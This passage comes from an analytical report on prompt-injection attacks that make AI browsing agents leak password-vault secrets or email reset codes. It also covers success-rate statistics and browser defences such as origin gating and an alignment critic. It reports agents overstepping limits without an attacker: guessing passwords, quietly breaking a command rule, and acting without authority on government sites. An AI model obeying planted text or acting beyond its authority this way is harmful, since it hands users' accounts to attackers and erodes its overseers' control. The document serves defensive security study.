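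1Password offered confirmation boxes that a web page can't cover, so that a deceived user sees what is about to happen. The box always appears for cards, but users have to turn it on for names and addresses. Such a box can interrupt an agent's attempt to fill in a password, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading an entry on the screen.

### Whose problem is it?

On 24 November 2025, three weeks after Zenity's report, 1Password concluded that its product and security model had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen's advisory, published on 30 January 2026, describes an "ecosystem-level risk". They point out that the attack does not break 1Password's encryption or bypass its controls, and that the extension does only what a signed-in user could do.

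Zenity agrees with most of this. It says the weakness is not specific to 1Password and blames the way AI browsers act inside a user's sessions, but it objects to the defaults. By the time Zenity published its post, 1Password had added a setting to turn off automatic sign-in, listed in the December release notes from 1Password (2025), and an option to ask before filling a login. Perplexity had improved its detection of planted text, made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation, and let users bar the agent from sites they name. But automatic sign-in and the long unlock period were still on unless users changed them.

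1Password warned in its advisory on clickjacking that people who turn off autofill tend to reuse weak passwords or copy and paste them into pages, and that for most users this is the greater danger. This is a good argument for convenient defaults in autofill, which people need at every shop and forum. It is a weaker argument for automatic sign-in to the web vault, which most people probably open far less often. Typing a password there would take little effort.

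1Password is right that Comet followed the attacker's instructions and that 1Password's encryption worked as intended. But 1Password chose to let an unlocked extension open the web vault without a password, and it could reverse that choice without waiting for any browser maker to act.

### The defaults today

In July 2026, 1Password disabled the setting that let its extension unlock 1Password.com. On 27 July a customer posting as hegguardo asked on 1Password's forum where the setting had gone, in a thread titled *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing*. A staff member replied the next day that the feature was temporarily disabled and that users would have to unlock 1Password.com by hand. The support team had told the customer that 1Password was adding safeguards and hoped to restore the feature, but gave no date.

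Zenity's complaint about automatic sign-in was therefore out of date by the end of July, and the attack as Zenity demonstrated it would have stopped at the sign-in page. A variant might still work. Zenity wrote that its attack would have been impossible with automatic sign-in disabled and the extension asking before it filled a login, but it did not claim that disabling automatic sign-in was enough by itself. In the second demonstration, the extension filled the account password into 1Password's settings page at the agent's request. If the extension will do the same on the sign-in page, the agent can get in with one more step. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

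Another July change is relevant to that gap. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 1Password was introducing Agentic Mode for all users alongside 1Password for Claude, its new way for Claude to sign in to sites. Agentic Mode turns on automatically when a compatible agent takes control of the browser, but users can turn it off. 1Password explains that while the mode is on, the extension removes its menus and prompts from the tab the agent controls, so the agent can't click them. According to *1Password in the browser 8.12.32*, the release notes 1P_SimonH of 1Password posted on 11 August 2026, the extension also no longer signs in to 1Password.com automatically during an Agentic Mode session.

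For a compatible agent, this blocks the route that Zenity used. 1Password's security page describes Agentic Mode for Claude and does not mention Comet, so the browser in the original demonstration may not have this protection. The mode also doesn't help if Marta unlocks the web vault herself and then gives the agent that tab. The agent is then inside a signed-in session, and 1Password lists what an agent does in such sessions among the risks it accepts.

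The August release also blocks users from pasting their Secret Key into a website. This should help against phishing, but Zenity's agent read the key on the screen and put it into a web address, which may not involve pasting.

Meanwhile, security researcher Guy Fischman had reported a separate weakness in automatic sign-in. The extension would give authentication details to almost any page on 1Password's domains, including test sites and marketing pages hosted on other companies' platforms. An attacker who took over one of those pages could have requested the details from the extension. 1Password called the scenario hypothetical because nobody had compromised such a page. It shortened the list of trusted addresses in version 8.12.21 of the extension and added a check on its servers. These changes don't block the vault route, in which the agent opens the genuine sign-in page.

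### Other password managers

Zenity's overview of its attacks covers five agentic browsers but names only one password manager, 1Password. No one appears to have published a test of an agent in another manager's web vault.

The closest result to an agent opening a password vault comes from LayerX, a browser security company, which in 2026 tricked six agents into fetching data from a page the user could open. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* mentions a password manager as something the same method could reach. The test used a harmless text file in a code repository, so despite the headline it does not show an agent opening a vault.

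Zenity argues that the problem extends beyond 1Password, which seems likely given how the attack works. Another product's exposure would depend on whether it has a web vault, whether an unlocked extension can open that vault without a password, and whether someone inside the vault can change the master password or export everything without further proof of identity. A manager that requires the master password each time and doesn't autofill it would have stopped Zenity's agent at the first page.

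## How often do agents do this, with an attacker and without one?

Researchers have taken over accounts through an inbox and through a password vault. The risk to an ordinary user depends on how often these attacks work, which is only partly known from published evidence. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible against one product on one day. Testers measure a success rate by repeating attacks under fixed conditions and counting how many work. An incident is something that happened outside a planned test of the attack, ideally with a record of who was affected.

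Demonstrated attacks are easy to mistake for real incidents. *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, covers Zenity's talk at Black Hat in August. Its AI-generated summary describes the flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property", although the talk was a set of demonstrations. *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, published by PointGuard AI, a company that sells AI security, notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

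### Five products at Black Hat

Zenity attacked five products, each through something the agent would ordinarily read or visit. The table combines SC Media's report of the talk with Zenity's overview.

| Product | What Zenity reached | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet | Local files, a 1Password account, control of the whole computer | Blocked access to local files; Zenity got past the block twice |
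| Claude in Chrome | Gmail and Google Drive; Slack, X and Claude accounts | Closed both reports without a fix, then released new general safeguards after the talk |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Amazon orders, WhatsApp messages, private GitHub repositories | Retired the browser four days after the talk |
| Edge with Copilot | Browsing history, a database on the user's computer | Left at least one reported flaw unpatched |
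| Gemini in Chrome | Servers in an Amazon cloud account, control of the user's computer | Patched everything Zenity reported and paid a $1,000 reward |

Only the attacks on Claude in Chrome and Comet targeted sign-in codes or a password manager. The others show what else an attacker can do through a logged-in session. In the Atlas attack, the agent filled the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas's restrictions stopped the agent from checking out, so it asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

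Gemini in Chrome did best, according to SC Media. Zenity couldn't get it to tamper with local files and had trouble making it open an address the attacker controlled. An agent that can't contact the attacker has fewer ways to deliver a stolen code or password, so this resistance matters for both routes to account takeover. Google's full set of patches also counted in its favour.

Zenity's own overview makes Gemini look less safe. Chrome tries to keep the agent away from pages served by programs on the user's computer, but Zenity got around this and reached a Jupyter notebook, a tool for writing and running code. Zenity then used the notebook to open a shell, a command line that can run almost any program and can normally read the user's files. SC Media may have meant only that Gemini could not open files directly. In a separate attack, Zenity planted false entries in the browser's history.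 Gemini treated them as facts about the user and deleted live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account.

We can't calculate a success rate from these accounts. Neither gives the number of attempts, and Zenity tried different attacks on different products, perhaps with very different amounts of effort. Zenity doesn't describe trying to get a sign-in code through Gemini, so Gemini's good results don't show whether it would hand one over.

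LayerX's test of six agents, which used a harmless text file in place of real secrets, also doesn't measure how often agents leak data. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that all six leaked the data and that most of the makers had not fixed the problem by the end of June. The result shows only that LayerX found something that worked on each product.

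Comparing the products' designs avoids some of these difficulties. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined how seven agentic browsers let the agent read and act on pages from different sites. They carried out a complete attack on one browser and found the conditions for it in several others. They also found that the browsers differed greatly in the access they gave the agent. This indicates which products give an attacker more to exploit, but not how often an attack on any of them would succeed.

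### Success rates in controlled tests

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an agent carries out the planted instructions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model, gives rates from several tests. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Does the attacker adapt? | Model alone | With safeguards |
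|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use | 129 | 10 | Yes, according to Anthropic | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | No successes |
| Computer use (the whole desktop) | 14 | 200 | Yes | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario |
| Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | 28 | Up to 15 | No, the attacks are fixed | 0.2% at one attempt; 2.0% within 15 | Not tested |

The browser test most closely resembles a browsing agent in a logged-in session. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic chose web environments in which the agent was certain to see them. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked, so the count of successful attacks doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

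The safeguards in this test were Anthropic's strongest set, auto mode, which combines content probes with an action classifier. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in one of the 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, success rates differed more than thirtyfold among Anthropic's models, from 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 to 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8.

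Neither column covers people who use Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic ran the test in, without auto mode. Cowork always uses the probes, so these users never work with the unprotected model, but Anthropic gives no browser result for the probes alone. In the computer-use test, where the probes were the only safeguard, they roughly halved the attack success rate for Opus 5 but left the same number of scenarios open to attack. If they do no better in a browser, the zero in the browser test depends mainly on the classifier.

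Anthropic argues that its tests are harder on agents than real attacks are, because real attackers don't know exactly what they are attacking and risk being detected each time they try. That seems fair for an attacker who sends emails blindly, but less convincing for one who installs the same product and practises on it, as Zenity's researchers could.

Anthropic designed and ran the browser test on its own products. It does not say whether any scenario involved a password, a sign-in code or a reset. It also does not say whether the testers refined their attacks against Opus 5 with auto mode on or against earlier models. If they used earlier models, the result of zero shows only that old attacks no longer work.

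The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark includes models from other companies. The security firm Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and several developers. Participants in a competition searched for text that would make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked across many models. Private data could include a password, but Anthropic doesn't single out credentials or one-time codes in its description.

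An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison, and its own model did best. However, the Claude models were tested without extra safeguards and the other companies' models may have had some, which should have put Claude at a disadvantage. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a desktop, so the ranking may not hold for browsing agents.

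Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for models available in spring 2026. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks delivered through connectors, which link a model to services such as an email account. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Outsiders could not use these documents to compare the three companies' browsing agents.

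Anthropic's rates have no simple trend either, because the company keeps changing the test. In 2025 it reported that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 in the browser, and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The later success rate against Opus 4.8 without safeguards was much higher than 8.0%. Harder attacks probably explain at least part of the difference, so comparing the two rates doesn't establish whether the models improved.

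### What a small rate means over a hundred pages

A low rate per attack can still add up. Suppose Marta's agent reads n hostile pages, and each one independently has a probability p of making the agent obey. The chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each hostile page independently has a 1% chance of a successful attack, an agent that visits a hundred of them has about a 63% chance of being compromised at least once. If the chance per page is 0.1%, the total is about 9.5%. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues on similar grounds that even a 1% vulnerability rate is unacceptable for an agent with a user's full access to banking, email and work systems.

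A measured rate of zero also does not rule out risk. If the 1,290 attempts (129 scenarios with ten attempts each) were independent, zero successes would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 0.23%. At that rate, Marta would have about a 21% chance of being successfully attacked at least once in a hundred hostile pages.

But Anthropic's own figures show that the attempts are not independent. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. If those successes had been spread at random across the 129 scenarios, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one. Only 11 did, with an average of more than four successes each, and no attempt succeeded in the other 118.

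Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show the same pattern over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded about 99% of the time.

Clustering changes who is at risk. In an extreme case, a planted text always works on one user's set-up in a hundred and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who sends everyone the text a hundred times still succeeds against only one user in a hundred, while the formula predicts 63. For repeated exposure to the same attack, the formula therefore overstates the average user's risk and greatly understates the risk to the vulnerable user.

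The risk also rises as attackers learn. Someone whose first email fails can write a different one, so p increases with practice. An email that works once may work on everyone with the same product and settings until the maker blocks it. Attackers could then take over many accounts in one week after months of taking over none.

Clustering also makes the zero successes in Anthropic's test less reassuring. If the ten attempts in a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test has closer to 129 independent observations than 1,290. The highest true rate consistent with the result is then about 2.3% of scenarios.

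Nobody has good figures for n, the number of hostile pages and messages an agent meets. For most people it is probably very small, because Google's search of the public web turned up mostly pranks and experiments. But an attacker targeting Marta can raise n by sending her more email.

A takeover is less likely than the agent obeying the planted text. The agent may obey and then find no open mail session, or deliver the code after it has expired. If the agent obeys in 1% of exposures and the remaining steps work half the time (both invented figures), then over a hundred independent exposures there is a 63% chance that it obeys at least once and a 39% chance of at least one takeover.

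### Passwords nobody offered

An agent can also misuse a credential when no attacker is involved. Suppose Marta asks her agent to download an invoice from a shop, but her session there has expired. The agent could stop and tell her, or it could click "forgot password", read the reset email, set a new password and fetch the invoice. Marta would then have a password she didn't choose, after a reset she never asked for. This wouldn't be account takeover, because no outsider would have gained anything.

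The closest documented case is in Anthropic's system card. During an evaluation, an unfinished version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service. The model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, then found another way in that had been left open. It did not use a password reset or a stored password. Anthropic classes attempts to access a service by illegitimate means as very rare.

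Anthropic found related behaviour in its internal use of the model. In less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, Opus 5 or an earlier version tried to get around a safety filter or a network restriction to finish its task. In one case, the model's instructions forbade fetching web pages with a particular command. The model acknowledged the rule in its written reasoning, but argued that it couldn't have been meant for this situation. It then used the command and didn't tell the user.

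A rate below one in ten thousand is low, but a single task can involve many responses, and the figure includes only what the monitoring caught. It also comes from work inside an AI company, where agents presumably don't often encounter expired shop sessions. Anthropic also had other models review summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. They found some in which the model worked around a restriction to reach tools, credentials or information it wasn't supposed to have, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

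Tom's Guide reports that agents Anthropic was testing took unauthorised actions on real government sites to fill out visa applications, and submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police. The article does not mention stolen or guessed passwords, so the case shows agents exceeding their authority but not breaking into accounts. In the same article, Rishi Bhargava of Descope says that "we're seeing agents" reset passwords, among other unexpected actions, but he gives no example.

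An attacker could also exploit this behaviour. If they know that an agent requests a reset when it reaches a sign-in page, they may not need to plant an explicit instruction. A page that asks the user to sign in again might be enough, and a filter for suspicious instructions would have little to flag. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this with a reset.

### Tests of how agents handle credentials

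1Password has published the Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM), which tests whether agents notice threats to passwords and other secrets while doing office work. A model gets a routine task, such as checking an inbox, in a simulated workplace that contains a hidden danger. The emails and credentials are all invented. The test has 30 scenarios, according to NHI Mgmt Group, which writes about the security of software identities.

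Safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%, and every model made at least one critical mistake, meaning one that would have leaked passwords, lost money or compromised a system in real life. The worst model averaged 20 critical mistakes per run, according to NHI Mgmt Group. In one test, 1Password asked a leading model to check the inbox, and within ten seconds it had opened a phishing link, taken the password from the vault and typed it into the fake sign-in page. 1Password says that models nearly always recognise a dangerous email when asked directly, but do worse when they encounter it during a task.

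A password manager's extension would not fill in a password on a lookalike site, but an agent that can read the password can type it anywhere.

One SCAM scenario involves no attacker. A user asks the agent to forward meeting notes to a colleague, and the notes contain passwords and access keys. Every model forwarded the notes without a warning, according to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*. This mistake is more forgivable than guessing a password because the user asked for the notes to be sent, and many human assistants would probably make it too.

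1Password then gave the models a 1,200-word document on how to think about threats before acting, and critical mistakes fell from 65 to 2. Six of the eight models now reliably caught the passwords in the meeting notes, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed them every time and GPT-4.1 Mini was inconsistent. This is a large improvement for such a simple measure, but 1Password wrote both the document and the test, so the improvement may be smaller for threats the company didn't think of. The test also uses fixed attacks, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the document. The two models that still struggled date from 2025, so the scores may not reflect the agents people use now.

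Government institutes have found that agents also mishandle data in ordinary work. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested three agents on tasks that required them to judge what data they needed and who should see it (Singapore AISI, 2026). None of the agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely. They often finished the task but opened information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. An agent that does this with access to an inbox might read a sign-in code it doesn't need. However, the agents worked through software tools, and the test did not focus on passwords.

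No published study appears to have measured how often an agent that meets a sign-in page asks for a reset on its own, or how often planted text gets an agent to request a code and pass it on. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an experimental set-up with some of the parts needed to measure this. Its agents can reach usernames and passwords saved in a Chrome profile, and its attacker controls only web content. But saved passwords are closer to the vault route. A test of the inbox route would also need a working mailbox and sites that send real reset messages to it.

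## What can the browser put out of the agent's reach?

In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with the strongest safeguards on. But those safeguards are models that check text and actions, and they could miss an attack unlike the ones in the test. A browser maker can also block the agent's access to the mailbox or the password vault entirely, so that the agent can't get in even if it obeys planted text.

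A hard limit is a restriction that ordinary program code enforces, regardless of the model's output. If the browser refuses to load a password manager's site in any tab the agent controls, the agent cannot open the web vault, even if it tries to follow instructions in an email. A model-based safeguard will sometimes fail, even if only rarely.

Hard limits also fail when programmers leave gaps in them. Perplexity blocked Comet from opening local files, and Zenity got past the block twice. But programmers can close such gaps, and the fix then works however the attacker words the next email.

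Roesner and Kohlbrenner distinguish between what an agent cannot do and what it will not do. It is often difficult to tell from outside which of these protects a browser's user. Firefox's AI mode was a clear case of an agent that cannot do something. When the user clicked a button to summarise the page, Firefox sent the model only the text of the outer page, which the researchers could check because Firefox displayed the whole prompt. Claude, Comet and Gemini did not follow instructions on a test page, but only because the models refused, and a better-written page might have changed the result.

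### Starting without the user's sessions

The simplest hard limit is to give the agent a browser that isn't signed in to any account. Atlas had a logged-out mode. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in that mode didn't use existing cookies and wasn't signed in to any account without the user's specific approval. If planted text sent the agent to Gmail, it would reach a sign-in page.

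Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, recommended this mode for any task that doesn't need the user's accounts. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, calls it "very smart" and works in a similar way himself, although he is sceptical of browsing agents in general.

Logged-out mode ended with Atlas, but a separate browser profile offers similar protection. Chrome keeps different cookies, saved passwords and extensions for each profile. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide to the extension that connects Chrome to the Codex agent, tells users with several profiles to install it in the one they want to use. Marta could create a profile for the agent, sign in to her grocery shop there, and keep her email and password manager in her usual profile. Planted text on the grocery site might still get the agent to fill her basket with the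 wrong things, but it couldn't get the agent into her mailbox.

In a mode that only withholds cookies, an unlocked password manager extension might sign the agent in again, because it doesn't need the site's cookie to fill in a password. A separate profile without the extension prevents this.

The separation tends to weaken with use. Sessions accumulate in ChatGPT's cloud browser unless the user clears them, which its settings allow site by site. OpenAI notes that when someone is using the desktop app's separate browser, ChatGPT may suggest Chrome if the Chrome extension can use an existing signed-in session. If Marta accepts, she avoids a sign-in, but the agent returns to the profile where she keeps everything else.

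### Closing particular sites

A list of blocked sites can keep the agent out of the user's most dangerous sessions while letting it use most of the others. Perplexity added such a list to Comet after Zenity Labs reported its findings. Zenity Labs considers the list the strongest of Perplexity's changes and writes that blocking 1Password's site would have prevented the vault attack. But the list is empty until the user adds sites one by one, and users who know to add a password manager already understand the risk better than most.

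OpenAI's Codex extension requests approval for each new website, and the user can allow it for one chat, allow it permanently or decline. Users can also put sites on a blocklist. The extension identifies a site by its host name, so Marta can't let the agent read newsletters in her webmail while keeping it out of password reset emails. If she has permanently allowed her webmail, the agent can return to it without further approval, even during a task unrelated to email.

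The cloud browser also asks for permission by default. According to OpenAI, its "Auto approve" setting has ChatGPT review the address and ask the user only if it seems unsafe. This replaces a hard limit with a model's judgment, which is a poor way to keep the agent out of a user's email because nothing about Gmail's address is unsafe. A site the user has blocked stays blocked under any setting.

Some companies choose which sites to restrict themselves. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report that Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks. Chrome asks the user before its agent opens certain sites that handle banking or medical information. These categories reflect the harms people would worry about first, which seldom involve their email inbox.

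### Saved passwords

Atlas's agent could not access saved passwords or use autofill data, according to an OpenAI help page. This protected the browser's own password store, but not necessarily a password manager's web vault open in another tab. The vault was a web page, and the help page listed no rule against the agent reading it.

OpenAI advertises autofill, password management and extensions in its July 2026 guide to the desktop app's browser, but does not repeat that the agent is barred from using them, so it is unclear whether this limit applies there. In Chrome, Google's agent must get the user's permission before Google Password Manager signs in to a site, and the model never receives the password directly.

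An agent that can read the sign-in form could learn a password as soon as the user or an extension fills it in, even if the agent can't open the password vault. Browsers show the password as a row of dots, but the page still contains the actual characters. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026, the agents in Atlas and Claude in Chrome read the text behind the dots, while Gemini in Chrome and Comet did not.

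### Google's design for Chrome

Google published the most detailed plan for limiting an agent inside a user's own browser in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 8 December 2025). Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported the launch of the agent, called auto browse, about seven weeks later.

In this design, a planning model reads web pages and proposes the next action. Google assumes that planted text may corrupt the planner, so it adds components that check the planner's proposals. These components don't receive web content, so the same text can't corrupt them.

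The main restriction extends the same-origin policy to the agent. For each task, a gating function sorts the relevant origins into two sets:

- On a read-only origin, the agent may read but not act.
- On a read-writable origin, it may also click and type.

The agent can't reach any origin outside the read-only and read-writable sets. Suppose Marta asks it to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe site could be read-only, the grocery shop would be read-writable, and her Gmail would be in neither set. If a comment under the recipe contained an instruction to open Gmail, the planner might propose this, but the gating function should block it because buying groceries doesn't require email. If the recipe page contained an advertisement from an unrelated origin, the browser would not send the advertisement's text to the model.

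The sets also restrict where information can go, because the agent can pass on what it has read only through a read-writable origin. In the grocery example, the shop is the only such origin.

Program code enforces the sets, but a model helps decide what belongs in them. When the planner wants to visit a new origin, a variant of Google's checking model judges whether the origin is relevant. If it judges wrongly, the browser enforces the wrong set. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google has not explained how it determines relevance or how well the decision withstands malicious input. Parker says this gating function never sees untrusted web content. An attacker therefore loses the most direct way to influence it, but a corrupted planner still chooses which origins to propose.

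The checking model is called the User Alignment Critic. After the planner chooses an action, the critic evaluates whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata describing the proposed action, not unfiltered page text. If it rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

This isolation also leaves the critic with less context. It could easily reject "open the password manager" during a grocery order, but some harmful actions look ordinary in a short description. For example, opening the newest message is a normal step in handling email, whether the message is a delivery notice or a reset code.

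Chrome also uses program code to check web addresses that the model writes, and allows only those that are known and public. This would block an address containing a stolen password, like the one Comet loaded in Zenity's vault attack. The check may also explain why Zenity had trouble getting Gemini to open an address the attacker controlled. It doesn't cover text that the agent types into a comment or message, so an attacker may still be able to receive a code that way.

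### What Google has released

As of December 2025, Google had built only a simpler version of the origin sets. Parker wrote that it tracked only the read-writable set and that Google would adjust the system after seeing how it affected real tasks. Google had not yet built the part meant to hide irrelevant content from the model.

In a January 2026 copy of the source code for Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is based, checks on navigation between origins, a built-in list of blocked sites and a prompt before sensitive sites were all on by default. A further check on every new origin was off. Comments in the code describe a "dark launch" mode for that check, in which the browser sends the new origin to a server for validation but only logs the reply. Developers use such trials to learn how often a restriction would have interrupted people. Google can change these settings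 remotely, so the defaults do not show what any particular user's browser did.

Around the time of the launch, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome still read frames (embedded pages) from other origins. A working read-only set should have hidden unrelated frames. But the researchers mostly asked Gemini to summarize pages they had already opened, and Google may not apply the agent's restrictions to those requests.

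The critic was apparently in use by August. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes it as part of auto browse and writes that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a similar limit to relevant websites and actions. Neither mentions a separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Google has released that part.

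When Zenity tested Gemini, the restrictions in force did not stop the attack that used false entries in the browser's history. Google has since patched that flaw, but the case suggests that an attacker may be able to make an unrelated site look relevant.

### The limits against the two routes

Another hard limit is preventing the agent from running new code inside web pages. Claude in Chrome was the only agent in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study that ran such code, and Zenity's attack on Gmail relied on that ability.

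The table assumes that each restriction works as its maker describes.

| Restriction | What enforces it | Inbox route | Vault route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode or separate profile | Program code | Stops it, unless the user signs in to webmail there or connects the mailbox | Stops it if the profile contains no password manager or vault session |
| Webmail on the blocked list | Program code | Stops it in the browser, but not through a connected mailbox | No effect |
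| Password manager's site on the blocked list | Program code | No effect | Stops Zenity's attack; the extension may still fill passwords on other sites |
| No saved passwords or autofill | Program code | No effect | Protects the browser's own store, but not necessarily an open web vault |
| No running code in pages | Program code | Makes the attack depend on the model at every step | No effect on Zenity's attack, which didn't use code |
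| Origin sets | Program code, after a model helps choose the sites | Stop it when the task doesn't involve email | Stop it when the task doesn't involve the vault |
| User Alignment Critic | A model | May stop it, but is weak when the request is vague | Has a good chance, since few tasks require opening the vault |
| Check on addresses | Program code | Closes one way of sending out the code | Closes the way Zenity sent out the password and Secret Key |

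The vault is easier to protect than email, because people want agents to read their email, but almost no ordinary errand requires an agent to browse a password manager's site. The browser could block that site by default, and few people would notice. Zenity has urged Perplexity and 1Password to make their strongest protections the default.

### When the task is the mailbox

Suppose Marta tells the agent to deal with her email. The gating function has to admit her webmail as a read-writable site, because the agent can't open or answer messages without clicking. An attacker has sent her an email containing planted text. The attacker uses another computer to ask the shop to reset her password.

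The shop's message arrives in the mailbox the agent is working through. The agent reads the code and sends it to the attacker in a reply. It has used only the site Marta told it to use, so the origin sets don't block anything. The check on web addresses doesn't help either, because the agent sends the code by email.

The weakness comes from treating a whole website as one unit. A mailbox holds messages from strangers alongside messages that can be used to get into the user's accounts. It can also send text to anyone, so an attacker who gets an agent to misuse it needs no other site.

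Origin sets would work much better against Brave's attack on Comet. Summarising a Reddit page doesn't require access to Perplexity's account page or Gmail, so a working gate should stop the agent before it learns the user's email address. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome began with a request to summarise emails, so the same gate would let the agent into the inbox.

The remaining defence is the critic, and how likely it is to block the reply depends on what Marta asked for. A reply to a stranger doesn't match a request to archive old newsletters, so the critic has grounds to veto it, but replying is part of the job if she asked the agent to deal with everything. When Atlas launched, Stuckey similarly considered asking an agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart generally safer than asking it to "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed".

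A connected mailbox could be safer than webmail in one respect, because Google's design also divides the planner's calls to other tools into those that read and those that write. If a connection allows only reading, the agent can see the code but can't email it to anyone. The attacker would then need the agent to write the code somewhere else, which the origin sets could prevent. In webmail, clicking to open a message and clicking to send one both count as acting on the site, so the distinction is less useful.

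### Hiding codes and recovery pages

A narrower restriction would let the agent use the mailbox but hide messages that give access to accounts. The mail provider could mark sign-in codes, magic links and reset messages, and the browser or connection could withhold them from the model. Marta would still see them.

Google's help page for auto browse lists the feature's safeguards, and OpenAI's guide to the cloud browser explains how users sign in and enter security codes. Neither describes a filter for messages containing one-time codes or a rule that keeps the agent off account recovery pages. Either company could have such safeguards without publishing them.

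A filter would have to recognise reset messages from thousands of senders in many languages. If it caught 95% of them and Marta had 40 accounts that reset by email (both invented figures), about two accounts would still be exposed, and an attacker could try each of the 40 in turn. The filter would also have to cover message previews, search results and notifications, since senders often put the code in the subject line. A connection that delivers messages one at a time would be easier to filter than a webmail page that the agent can view as a screenshot.

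Some users would object because they want the agent to fetch codes. An agent that signs in to a utility company to download a bill may need the code the company has just emailed. With the filter, Marta would have to fetch the code herself, perhaps when she had left the agent to work alone.

Websites could also set rules for agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner discuss ceLLMate, a research system by Meng and colleagues in which the browser enforces policies that websites supply. A shop could use such a policy to bar agents from its password reset form and from the page where customers change their email address. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that every policy has to be correct and that writing policies burdens web developers. A shop with a careless recovery flow is probably less likely to write a good policy.

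Barring agents from recovery pages would only partly block the inbox route. The attacker can request the reset and enter the code from another computer, as in Zenity's takeover of a Slack account, so the agent only has to read the message. Hiding the message from the agent would stop the attack whether the agent or the attacker uses the recovery page.

Settings pages are different, because some changes can only be made from inside the account. 1Password could have prevented the account takeover Zenity demonstrated by blocking agents from its settings pages, if it could tell that an agent was using the browser.

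### What the limits cost

The safest agents in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests were also the least useful. Firefox's AI mode could summarise a page but not act on it, and Copilot in Edge, according to its own reply, couldn't control a website. If an agent has no way to click, planted text can't make it click, but the user has to do the task instead.

Companies have loosened strict limits to make their agents more useful. OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to websites at launch, but it could by the following month. The Codex extension is mainly for tasks that need the user's signed-in sessions, and OpenAI's guide lists Gmail among the sites it is for.

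Even a good check interrupts legitimate work. Suppose a critic wrongly rejects 1% of harmless actions, independently, and a task takes 50 actions (again, invented figures). The chance of at least one wrong rejection is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

A rejection doesn't always ruin the task, because the planner may find another way to finish it. But if customers meet an obstacle in two out of five tasks, the company will want to relax the check, and each relaxation also lets through more of the actions an attacker wants. Parker writes that Google will tune its system to reduce "unnecessary friction while improving security", which may be possible at first, while the rules are still crude.

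### Banning the agent

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised organisations to block AI browsers. An effective ban stops both routes, but it also prevents employees from using the agent for harmless tasks.

A ban also has to cover the right products. A company that blocked Atlas and Comet would still allow an agent added to Chrome as an extension, and might miss a cloud browser working with a connected mailbox.

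For a less drastic option, administrators can use the policies in Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a guide for administrators, which control where auto browse can act and include lists of allowed and blocked addresses. A company could use them to block the agent from its webmail and password manager for every employee at once, rather than relying on each user to find a setting, as Comet does. Berschadski also promises that an agent will get no more access to company data than the employee has. That protects other people's files but doesn't affect either takeover route, since employees are allowed to read their own email and open their own vaults.

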